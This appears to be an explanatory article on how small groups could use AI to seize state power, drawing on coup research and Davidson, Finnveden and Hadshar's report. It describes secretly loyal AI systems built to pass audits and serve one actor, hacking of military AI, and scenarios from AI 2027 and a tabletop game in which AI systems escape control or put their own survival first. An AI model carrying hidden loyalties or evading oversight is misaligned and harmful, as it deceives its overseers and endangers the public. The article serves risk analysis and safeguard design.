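# How small groups could use AI to seize power

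## How small groups have seized power

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI systems supply force, skill or labour that would otherwise have to come from many willing people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the idea at length in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. In such scenarios, heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies seize power. The danger comes from these people, and their AI systems may do exactly what they want, whereas much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

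No small group has yet used AI to seize power. But people have seized power, or tried to, several hundred times with the help of other people. Political scientists have counted these cases, interviewed participants and modelled how an officer chooses a side when he has only a few hours to decide. Their work describes what small groups have needed so far, and therefore what AI would have to supply.

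### Three ways to take a state

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers or other elites, to remove the government by force or the threat of it. On 4 June 1979, for example, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and a group of young officers overthrew General Fred Akuffo, the head of Ghana's military government.

In a self-coup, a leader who holds office lawfully keeps or extends his power illegally. Khaled el-Azm, for example, became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence in the assembly. He then dissolved parliament, began to rule by decree and sought powers the constitution did not give him.

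Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader gradually weakens the courts, legislature, press and elections, often through formally legal acts. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discussed it in episode 46 of *AXRP*, a podcast on AI risk, and gave Venezuela as the clearest case. He said it was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, and that most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. He uses "executive coup" for both executive aggrandizement and self-coups, and admits that it is hard to say on which day such a coup happened.

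Coup statistics depend on how a coup is defined. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count only illegal and overt attempts by elites within the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. They therefore treat a revolt by Nepalese police over bad rations as a mutiny, and the Tanzanian army's removal of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979 as an invasion. They also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments often invent them as a pretext for repression. Their definition includes attempts by civilians in government, such as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, who tried to take over in 1962 and failed for lack of military support. A definition that covered only soldiers would leave out failures of that kind and make coups look more successful than they are.

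Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 self-coups, which their codebook marks as cases where the sitting executive seized power for himself. Their counts therefore don't cover takeovers by leaders already in office. The counts contain no precedent for a takeover by a private company either, because a company's managers are outside the state.

### Why rulers need people who could refuse

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to disperse crowds, collect taxes and keep ports open, and any of them can stall, leak or refuse. Most of the time they obey, even when they dislike him. Davidson says on the AXRP podcast that they do so because they watch each other. An official who hates the regime expects his colleagues to arrest him if he works against it. They would, even though they may hate it as much as he does, because they expect to be arrested themselves if they let him go.

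Plotters still depend on other people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where soldiers who had taken power later handed it back to a more democratic government because too much of society would not cooperate with them. Soldiers have families and neighbours in that society, so it is hard for them to keep forcing everyone to obey. A ruler also has to justify himself to the people he relies on, which limits what he can ask of them. Davidson thinks a US president would find it very hard to get the army's active help in breaking the law, because its members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too.

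He argues that AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would replace the people whose refusal to cooperate can now hinder a seizure of power.

### Battle, election or coordination

If nobody can rule alone, plotters must quickly get many others to go along without having asked them beforehand. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the American political scientist Naunihal Singh, is about this problem. Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on about 300 hours of interviews. He studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 most closely.

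Singh argues that both sides in a coup belong to the same country and would like to govern it intact, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They therefore hold back from heavy force, and a side that starts losing surrenders or runs. Singh was responding to one of two older views, which treats a coup as a small battle. Edward Luttwak, its best-known exponent, assumes that the more competent side wins, so his handbook on the coup d'état stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill.

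The other view treats a coup as a violent election, won by whichever side persuades more of the undecided. Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers, who had been on both sides of failed and successful coups, count against this view. Most said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They thought about their own safety and that of the soldiers under them, and joined whoever looked likely to win.

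Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from his book by Good Authority, a political science site). Each officer has to guess what the others will do, knowing that they are guessing about him. The plotters therefore need to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact".

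This reading explains several familiar features of coups. Plotters head for the radio station, and Singh advises them to spend little airtime on their grievances and to say that they have won and that the army is with them. In another common tactic, which Davidson recounts from the book, the leader meets with the top commanders and announces that everyone present has agreed to the coup, although only some have. Everyone sees that nobody objects, so the rest agree too.

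Singh finds that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher ranks. He explains this by the fact that a general can call that meeting and a captain can't. Generals have the connections and authority to shape what everyone else believes. Middle-ranking officers command troops but have less influence over the rest of the army, and their coups more easily lead to bloodshed. Attempts from the bottom of the army fail most often, but they are not rare. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and finds that senior officers form the largest group, with a substantial share for middle and low ranks and only a few civilians. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) treats the coup "from above" as a separate type, in which leading officers move against civilian partners in a power struggle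 inside an authoritarian elite.

### Ten commanders

Whether commanders join a coup can depend heavily on what they expect each other to do. Suppose ten commanders with equal forces hold the garrisons around a capital. Each will join a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join.

Suppose ten commanders are each deciding whether to join a coup. If each expects the others to join, all ten do and the government falls. If each expects the others to stay in barracks, none of them joins and the coup fails, even though the troops, the weapons and the commanders' private opinions of the president are the same.

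There is also no stable halfway point. If six or more have joined, every holdout can count at least five rebels and has reason to join. If four or fewer have joined, each rebel can count at most three allies and has reason to leave. If exactly five have joined, each rebel sees only four others and wants to leave, while each of the five loyalists sees five rebels and wants to join, so the next news they receive will decide the outcome.

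Suppose three of the ten are plotters who can't turn back. Each of the other seven then needs to expect only two more to join. The plotters falsely announce on the radio that they hold five garrisons. If the seven believe it, they all join, and the plotters end up with all ten garrisons, twice as many as they claimed. A loyal general on another channel can use the same trick against the plotters by reporting that two of the three have surrendered.

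A minority can beat a majority that fails to act together. Davidson points out that a third of an army will lose to the other two thirds if those two thirds know that they agree. But a tenth may win without the others' active support if the others are unsure of one another, hear that the outcome is already settled and do nothing.

The strength of a regime limits what people can bring about by believing in it. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) describes the same situation with a model that can be fitted to data. In the model, a coup succeeds if A, the share of potential participants who join, is at least as large as θ (theta), the strength of the regime. If θ is zero or less, any attempt brings the regime down. If θ is above 1, the regime survives even if everybody joins. Between these values, the outcome depends on how many people join. The ten commanders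 face a regime with θ = 0.6, because six of them must join to bring it down.

Baker and colleagues then assume that nobody knows θ exactly. Each person gets his own slightly wrong reading of it and joins if the reading falls below some cutoff. He gains b if he joins and the coup succeeds, and he loses k if he joins and it fails. Someone right at the cutoff is indifferent, so with P as his estimate of the chance of success,

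P × b = (1 − P) × k, which gives P = k / (b + k).

When the readings become very precise, the model's equations reduce to the rule that the regime falls if θ is no greater than b / (b + k). If the prize b equals the penalty k, the threshold is 0.5, so the commanders' regime, with θ at 0.6, survives. It falls only if the prize is at least one and a half times the penalty.

So a little private uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome instead of two, and stakes and strength determine what people believe. This qualifies the ten-commander story, but it is unclear by how much. Baker and colleagues themselves cite laboratory experiments that give this kind of prediction only limited support. People in a real coup also hear the same broadcast at the same time, and a shared signal like that makes both outcomes possible again.

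### Moscow, August 1991

Singh's hardest case is the August 1991 attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. A group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined him and declared that they were in charge. They had the support of the army's leadership, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, and far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who held out in the parliament building. If coups are decided like battles, this one should have succeeded, and it also had good odds on Singh's own figures for the plotters' rank.

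The Soviet coup of August 1991 lasted three days. In Singh's account, which Orbach retells, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were decrepit old generals with no following, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters heard it too and became almost certain that their troops would not obey. They called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon after. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

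The order to attack never went out, so nobody learned whether the troops would have obeyed it. If they would have, the plotters lost because they wrongly expected the troops to refuse. If not, the plotters were right about their army, and Yeltsin's propaganda only helped them realize it sooner. Singh's theory requires only that this expectation decided the outcome, which it did in either case. But the second possibility leaves more room for soldiers' own opinions of their orders to matter than he usually allows.

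### Where the theory strains

Reviewers have questioned that point. The statistical support rests on two correlates of success, the rank of the leaders and the outcomes of earlier coups. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, observes that higher rank may simply bring more firepower. Rabinowitz doubts the second correlate as well, because officers can easily blame an earlier failure on the plotters' incompetence. She also cites the 1967 attempt in Ghana, where the conspirators controlled the message and senior officers were too confused to resist, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested the conspirators. Loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination in that case.

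Orbach's objections draw on cases from outside the period Singh studied. When German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, they told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and this influenced many for an afternoon. The claim lost credibility once the radio reported that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow their generals against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers led by junior officers occupied part of the city. The army leadership wavered until the emperor ordered the revolt put down, after which no one with influence could support it.

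These cases weaken Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter, but they do less to undermine the coordination theory. Hitler's survival and the emperor's order worked by changing what each officer expected the others to do. Ideology determined in advance which claims a plotter could hope people would believe.

The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey fits the theory less well, because the rebels did roughly what it recommends and still failed. They took the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan, whom they had failed to kill, spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that no one in a modern country can monopolise information, and that both sides must now compete for belief while their rivals are still talking. The advice to seize radio stations is dated, but plotters still need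 people to believe them, and that may have become harder to achieve.

*A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) argues that a country where bloodless coups are a habit needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, as in Chile under Allende. Most of Singh's detailed evidence comes from a country of the first kind. In a state that has not had a coup in living memory, officers may all be so sure that a coup would fail that a broadcast would hardly change their minds.

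### How often coups happen, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the perpetrators seize and hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt in Moscow counts as a failure. They found 457 attempts in 94 states from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successes each in 1963 and 1966. Smaller waves came in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, and attempts have generally declined since then.

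Later versions of the same dataset list 491 coup attempts by the end of 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Subtracting the earlier total leaves 34 attempts in the thirteen years after 2010, or fewer than three a year, compared with seven or eight a year over the earlier period. A little over half of the 34 succeeded. The figures for the years after 2010 are rough because Powell and Thyne also revise older entries.

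Coups have continued since. An elite army unit ousted Madagascar's president in October 2025, which Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* lists among the continent's successful coups. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes a coup attempt on 7 December 2025 in Benin, long one of West Africa's steadier democracies. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt to their data the day it happened and said they would revise the data substantially in the following weeks, so any current total is provisional.

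The number of coups also depends on the definition. Chansirik's *Documenting Coups D’état That Occurred After World War II* describes a University of Illinois list of 943 events between 1945 and 2019, about twice as many as under the narrower definition used for the one-half success rate. The list includes attempts by rebels as well as soldiers, and planned coups that were never carried out.

### Why half of them fail

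The number of coup attempts has collapsed, but the success rate has stayed near 50%. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that this is because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. If so, governments could become harder to overthrow without plotters failing more often, because fewer would try. The success rate would then reflect the odds plotters require before they act, and would be very weak evidence about the regimes they attack.

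By the same arithmetic as for the indifferent commander above, a plotter who expects to gain as much from victory as he would lose in defeat acts when his chance of success reaches one half. If a government doubles its palace guard, fewer conspiracies will reach even odds, so there will be fewer attempts, but those that go ahead will still have about even odds. On this model, a technology that made coups easier would lead to more attempts but might not change the share that succeed, which complicates forecasting from these data.

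The explanation assumes that the gains and losses are roughly equal, and nobody has a good way to compare the value of ruling a country with the harm of being executed. The success rate has also varied more than the long-run average suggests. Powell and Thyne report that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. With so few cases, this is weak evidence against Capozza, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about one time in eight.

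His model keeps the coordination problem but confines it to an elite whose members carry unequal weight, depending on their arms, command and proximity. Numbers add nothing, or in his phrase, "a mass mob is not a small coup". A colonel of the presidential guard, who may have all three sources of weight, can therefore matter more than ten thousand civilians in a square, who have none. Niger fits this model fairly well. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard when he took power there in 2023. According to the defence ministry's account in Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026), the soldiers who rose against him in 2026 attacked the palace from outside and took officers hostage at a base. They then lost the base, reportedly to forces with Russian help.

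Some wider evidence supports the claim about proximity. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that coups are more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the leader, and that they are less likely to capture him where he has set up a presidential guard as a counterweight to the army. Erdoğan's escape in 2016 fits this pattern. The claim that numbers don't matter is more doubtful. Even if crowds are useless for carrying out a coup, they can help stop one, as they did in Turkey.

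Capozza also differs from Singh on how undecided officers behave. In Capozza's model, winners purge losers, so an officer who lets others do the fighting risks joining too late, and he hurries to choose a side. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a contender, unless he seems so vindictive that officers decide his junta is not worth joining. Terror can also protect a ruler from coups, but even the most brutal ruler depends on others to run the state, and purges remove them. In the extreme case, nobody attempts a coup because there is nothing left worth taking.

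### What a plotter needs

Singh and Capozza disagree about how much armed force matters. Their accounts, combined with the problem of governing afterwards, imply that a plotter has four needs. So far, plotters have had to rely on other people to meet all four.

- **Force.** He needs enough armed strength, close enough to the leader and the main institutions, to make resistance look dangerous. It can be a small fraction of the army. Someone still has to carry the weapons and be willing to use them on fellow citizens.
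- **Coordination.** Those who command the remaining forces must expect one another to join or stand aside. A plotter can seldom ask them in advance, because each one he asks may report him.
- **Information.** Before the attempt he has to keep his own plans secret and judge who would waver. Once it starts he has to get his version of events believed while his opponents are broadcasting theirs.
- **Acquiescence.** Judges, officials, engineers and the public must carry on under the new rulers, or at least not stop work together. This need lasts as long as the regime does, and it gives a say to people who never had a weapon or a place in the plot.

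## Classifications, scenarios and exercises

Until now, anyone plotting to seize power has needed force, coordination, information and acquiescence from other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) classifies the ways a plotter might get these from AI systems. It starts with three risk factors, conditions under which AI would serve a few people instead of an institution, and then describes how those people could seize the state.

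### Three risk factors

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly puts one leader's orders above the law and other authorities. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. He insists that the systems give his orders priority and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

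A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to advance a particular actor's interests. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, who does his ordinary job while working for someone else. They don't count simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because a secretly loyal system would have to serve that actor in situations that nobody foresaw when they built it.

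Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that others, including those who should check their power, cannot. The system may have no unusual loyalties. Those with access use it to design weapons, plan campaigns or look for gaps in a constitution, while their opponents have nothing as good.

Singular and secret loyalties in AI systems matter for a coup only once the state depends on the systems' work, for example in the army or the ministries. Exclusive access can matter earlier, while the AI still runs only inside the company or agency that built it, so a legislature that monitored only government purchases would miss this risk.

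### How much labour AI could supply

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They report that many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within five or ten years, and they consider it probable enough that its implications are worth exploring. But they also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimates for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

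To show why such systems could replace a ruler's human supporters, they estimate how many of them one company could run in 2030. They take a forecast of computing power from Epoch AI, a research institute. By then the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and in use 40% of the time:

10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second.

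Published estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies at the low end, and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion at the high end.

A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of nearly five people. The company would therefore have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

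Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the brain, where the highest estimate is ten thousand times the lowest. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of the range of copies. They argue that recent progress in AI suggests human-level work needs relatively little computation, and that automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with few or no human researchers, would probably reduce that amount further. Anyone who doubts that automated research will succeed has less reason to favour the high figures.

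The size of the company's workforce depends heavily on the brain estimate. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, measured in full-time jobs. At the bottom of the range, the company would have a quarter as many workers, which would make it a huge laboratory but one that governments could match. With a middle brain estimate of 10¹⁵, it would have 500 million workers, or 25 times the world's research workforce, and at the top of the range it would have 2,500 times that workforce. Davidson and colleagues add that greater skill could multiply each copy's output by ten or more.

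The same chips could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person, without stopping, does 30 eight-hour workdays of thinking in a day. For a plotter who needs a plan before his opponents meet in the morning, speed may matter more than the number of copies. Neither speed nor extra copies would give him materials, test ranges or factories, so the worker-equivalents overstate how quickly he could turn designs into weapons.

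### How the factors reinforce one another

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. Few people then see how the company builds its next model. He orders the systems to make that model secretly loyal to him, and once it is in use, it helps make its successors secretly loyal to him too. Some of those successors eventually design or control weapons. External auditors might detect the loyalty if they had AI as good as the company's, but he has kept the best systems for himself.

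Davidson and colleagues expect a secret loyalty to spread in this way. Singular loyalty removes the engineers who might have refused or talked. Exclusive access leaves the auditors with less capable AI. The secret loyalty then extends the executive's influence to institutions that would never have agreed to obey him.

The sequence depends heavily on its first step. Davidson and colleagues concede that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. They expect it to become easier once AI systems can do that work. If human engineers still play a real part in development, the executive, like earlier plotters, has to recruit accomplices.

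A head of state could combine the factors in a different order, for example by using exclusive access to get advice on how to push loyal systems into the army over his opponents' objections. On AXRP, Davidson called this the most obvious use of exclusive access. He was unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup without such systems, unless one accepts strong claims about what superhuman AI could invent. He thought loyal military systems could be enough without exclusive access, because a leader whom all the robots obeyed would have little need for clever advice.

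### The routes and what they require

Davidson and colleagues describe four military routes. The simplest is a flawed command structure. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some illegal orders from the head of state.

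Another route is to build secret loyalties into military AI systems, which would pass the army's tests and later act for someone else. Davidson suggested on AXRP that it might be enough for 10% of the systems to have these loyalties if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction, which designers may consider the safe default, would then let the minority win, as when most of an army stays in barracks.

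A plotter could also hack military AI that other people built. In one scenario, only the president and a few other senior officials have access to the best hacking systems, and the president uses them to disable part of the automated army and impose martial law with the rest. He can do this on a large scale if a single AI project designed most of the army's systems, because they may then share software and weaknesses. The remaining route is to build new forces quickly and in secret, as a company with automated factories might.

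AI could also help people seize power by conventional means. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack the adviser to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and is a fait accompli. In Singh's terms, this is a new way of "making a fact". But private advice, unlike a radio broadcast, has this effect only if officers know that their colleagues use the same adviser. An officer who telephoned a friend might also learn that the claimed support did not exist.

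Their other conventional scenario begins as executive aggrandizement and ends as a self-coup. A head of state puts all development of the most capable AI systems under a new agency that only he can fully access. His party uses AI-written messages to win landslides, and he has opponents watched and selectively prosecuted. Then he stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

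Each route has different preconditions. Davidson and colleagues propose rules to block the routes, and the last column lists who would have to make such rules work.

| Route | AI capability needed | Where AI must already be in use | Who could attempt it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robots and autonomous weapons that can replace soldiers | The army | Head of state, senior commanders | Officers who share control of the systems, courts with a veto over orders |
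| Secret loyalty in military AI | The same, plus a loyalty that survives testing | AI development, then the army | Executives of AI companies; less probably officials, senior employees or foreign agents | Auditors who can inspect models and training data, rival suppliers |
| Hacking of military AI | Hacking skill well ahead of the army's defences | The army, in systems with shared weaknesses | Anyone with exclusive access to the best hacking systems | Security teams who get those systems first, reviewers of how people use them |
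| Rapid, secret build-out | Automated weapons research and manufacturing | Factories and laboratories, but not necessarily the army | Executives of AI companies; leaders or officers who abuse procurement | Government inspectors of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |
| Military coup with AI assistance | Hacking and strategic advice | Advice to officers | Senior officers | Officers with independent advice and communications, loyal troops |
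| Executive aggrandizement or self-coup with AI assistance | Political strategy, persuasion, legal analysis, surveillance | Some government work; more if AI replaces officials | Head of state and close allies | Legislators, judges, election officials, opponents with comparable AI |

In the first three routes, the plotter cannot act until the army has automated, which takes years of decisions by ministers, generals and procurement officials who may have no part in his plans. The two conventional routes need less automation, so they could become practical sooner. Every row still has human gatekeepers, people whose consent or refusal can decide whether a seizure of power succeeds. Many of them are now auditors and engineers, who can do their job only if somebody gives them access.

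Descriptions of the military routes also include little about how the new ruler would govern. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could replace strikers, but this requires automation throughout the economy, much more than a coup requires. A plotter who had robot soldiers but still needed human engineers, tax officials and dockers could seize the capital and then face the same kind of refusal to cooperate that made soldiers in Ghana hand back power.

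### Who would do it

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a conversation with the journalist Robert Wiblin, Davidson also used a simpler classification. It has three threats: military coups that subvert existing forces, private groups that build their own armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. In this classification, a secret loyalty is a feature that could make any of the three harder to detect. Private force also gets more weight than in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where it is only one of several military routes.

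On the AXRP podcast, Davidson classified the risk by who would seize power and compared heads of state with companies. A company has exclusive access to the AI systems from the start because it builds them, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But the company has to hide what it is doing. If it trained a secret loyalty into a model and someone kept a copy, a new test might expose the loyalty five years later. A president can act openly by claiming that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Davidson saw arguments on both sides and did not decide which was more likely.

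The arms industry is an obvious reason to doubt that a company could use AI to seize power. Arms manufacturers have long made weapons that could defeat a government, but Davidson knew of none that had used them to stage its own coup. He explained that they need soldiers to operate the weapons, and that an army buys from several firms, which would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. The need to collude would be a weaker obstacle if only one to three companies had the strongest AI and their systems designed everyone's weapons.

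Among countries, he thought the risk was highest in those that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the ruler has completed at least half the steps. AI might only cement the existing system there, and few people would call that a coup.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built five scenarios for advanced AI by consulting experts, identifying the main uncertainties and combining possible answers to them. They explore consolidation of corporate power, competition between states, rapid self-improvement of AI and a plateau in its capabilities. Through such consolidation, a company could come to dominate a society without any identifiable seizure of power. Most of the routes to power described above would be unavailable if AI plateaued well short of expert level.

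The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* considers how people outside the institutions might seize power. It discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with strong hacking abilities. According to the post, competitors' models and eventually freely available ones will probably match those abilities, so fewer people with less expertise could disrupt important digital infrastructure. The post uses the term "minimum viable coalition" for the smallest group that could succeed.

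This concern is nearly the opposite of the one about exclusive access, because here the danger grows as capabilities spread. Both could be right about different things. A handful of hackers might cut off a capital's electricity at a tense moment, but that would not give commanders a reason to obey them. The hackers would be more dangerous if they helped a general or president who was waiting for a crisis.

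### *AI 2027* and the committee

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how one event could lead to the next, which lists of routes leave out. It tells a detailed story of the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It was the first major publication of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. The story has two endings. In one, the AI systems have goals that nobody intended, escape human control and kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. In the other, a small committee of officials and the chief executive of the company that built the systems keeps control of them.

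The second ending is more hopeful, but it could still lead to a seizure of power. A summary of *AI 2027* warns that the committee could try to use the systems to make its power permanent. Its members would not need to use force or win military support, because they would have gained control through a series of official decisions. This fits a remark by Davidson and colleagues that, in the most plausible scenarios, the perpetrator first seeks much more moderate power and only later has the chance to take full control.

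Whether a committee is safer than a single ruler depends on its rules. If every important order needs several members' approval, members can block it by withholding approval. But if one member can secretly give orders alone, the others might find out only after the AI systems have carried out the orders.

The two endings may also be harder to separate than the story suggests. *AI-enabled coups*, a post accompanying the paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that power seizures by people and by AI systems have quite similar threat models, and rates the two risks as comparably important. One reader objected in the post's discussion that an attempted takeover by people could easily lead to one by AI systems. A plotter has to trust his AI systems with enough power to defeat the state, and he can't easily have other people supervise them. If the systems have hidden goals of their own, his coup also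 removes the people who would have opposed them.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its timeline is close to what its writers thought was the single most likely outcome. Their median estimate for human-level AI was somewhat later, and they disagreed among themselves. The plot is also uncertain, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

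### Tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people take the roles of governments, companies or officials and a facilitator tells them how events respond to their decisions. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also runs exercises set in the story's world. If these exercises produce events similar to the story's, that is only weak confirmation of it, because the story and the exercises share many assumptions.

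*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one such afternoon from a player's point of view. There were about a dozen people, including two who played the US president and his chief of staff, one who represented the entire AI safety community, and the narrator, who played the AI. A dice roll went badly for humanity, so the narrator's character, though not evil, had to put its own survival before what was right for people. This was one of the most important facts about the simulated world, and it depended on the dice rather than on anything the president or the companies had done.

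Players can still learn from such a game, because it can reveal steps and conflicts that writers easily overlook when they control all the characters. An official in a written scenario "gains access" to a system, but the person who plays him has to ask someone for it, and that person may refuse or ask why. The player acting as chief of staff may discover that loyalty to the president conflicts with the duty to answer the legislature honestly.

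The largest body of published experience comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which participants play AI developers and states such as the United States and China. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. They found that developing advanced AI typically led to races between states or companies and that cooperation was very difficult. In their view, the races made both safety and geopolitical failures more likely.

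These findings bear on one precondition in the table. Fear of a rival is the main reason Davidson and colleagues give for expecting armies to automate before they have adequate safeguards, and players who feel that fear do seem to race. But a game in which each team plays a whole state or company is poorly suited to studying a coup. If one team plays the United States, the game may leave out a struggle between the president and Congress, or teammates may settle it amicably.

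*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports on four runs of an exercise scenario called Robot Insurgency. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In RAND's format, a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through the scenario. They discuss options that their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president.

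Running one scenario four times can show which reactions recur and which reflect one group's habits. To study AI-enabled coups, however, the exercise would need a different brief, because its players advise a president whose authority they accept. The president could instead be the one seizing power. Organizers could give some players evidence of his plan and others a reason to protect him, then record who told whom about the plan.

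Nobody appears to have published a count of how often players in any of these exercises seized control of a state. Even a complete count would not measure the probability of a real seizure, because the organisers choose the players, the starting position and often the odds on the dice. Players also know that the game ends in a few hours and that nobody will go to prison, so they do not act under the fear for their lives that guided the Ghanaian officers Singh studied.

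The available probabilities are personal judgements. Davidson told AXRP's host that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that some conditions, such as a very small number of companies having superintelligent AI, were fairly likely. He thought about two other steps were doubtful, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the attempt succeeding technically, and gave each perhaps 40%, which multiplies to 16%. He also wondered whether 10% was too low, since a company and a head of state could each make an attempt and the two risks might have to be added.

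## Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems

Davidson's 10% estimate depends partly on very few companies having the strongest AI. Exclusive access helps a plotter only while it lasts. Access can narrow because fewer organizations build the strongest systems, or because fewer people inside those organizations can use them. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the second kind of narrowing.

### Fewer companies at the frontier

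The rising cost of training is the simplest reason to expect fewer developers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company pays that sum once and can then serve each extra customer cheaply, so frontier AI has features of a natural monopoly. The first company to automate AI research could also pull far ahead before its competitors do the same. A government might also merge the remaining projects, to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states or to pool chips. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

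So far, several developers have stayed near the frontier despite the cost. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150 on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. At least seven other American and Chinese developers were within thirteen points of the top. According to Epoch AI, frontier scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so thirteen points is roughly ten months of progress.

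Followers can also reach a given level of capability with less computation than the leader used. V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro's training took about a seventh as much computation, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Even if rising costs leave few companies able to reach the frontier first, others may therefore still be able to follow.

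Centralization could reduce the number of leading AI developers much faster than cost could. In mid-2026 the leading American models still came from competing companies, but a government that feared losing a war might merge those companies within months. The number of developers in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how many there would be in that situation.

### How long a lead lasts

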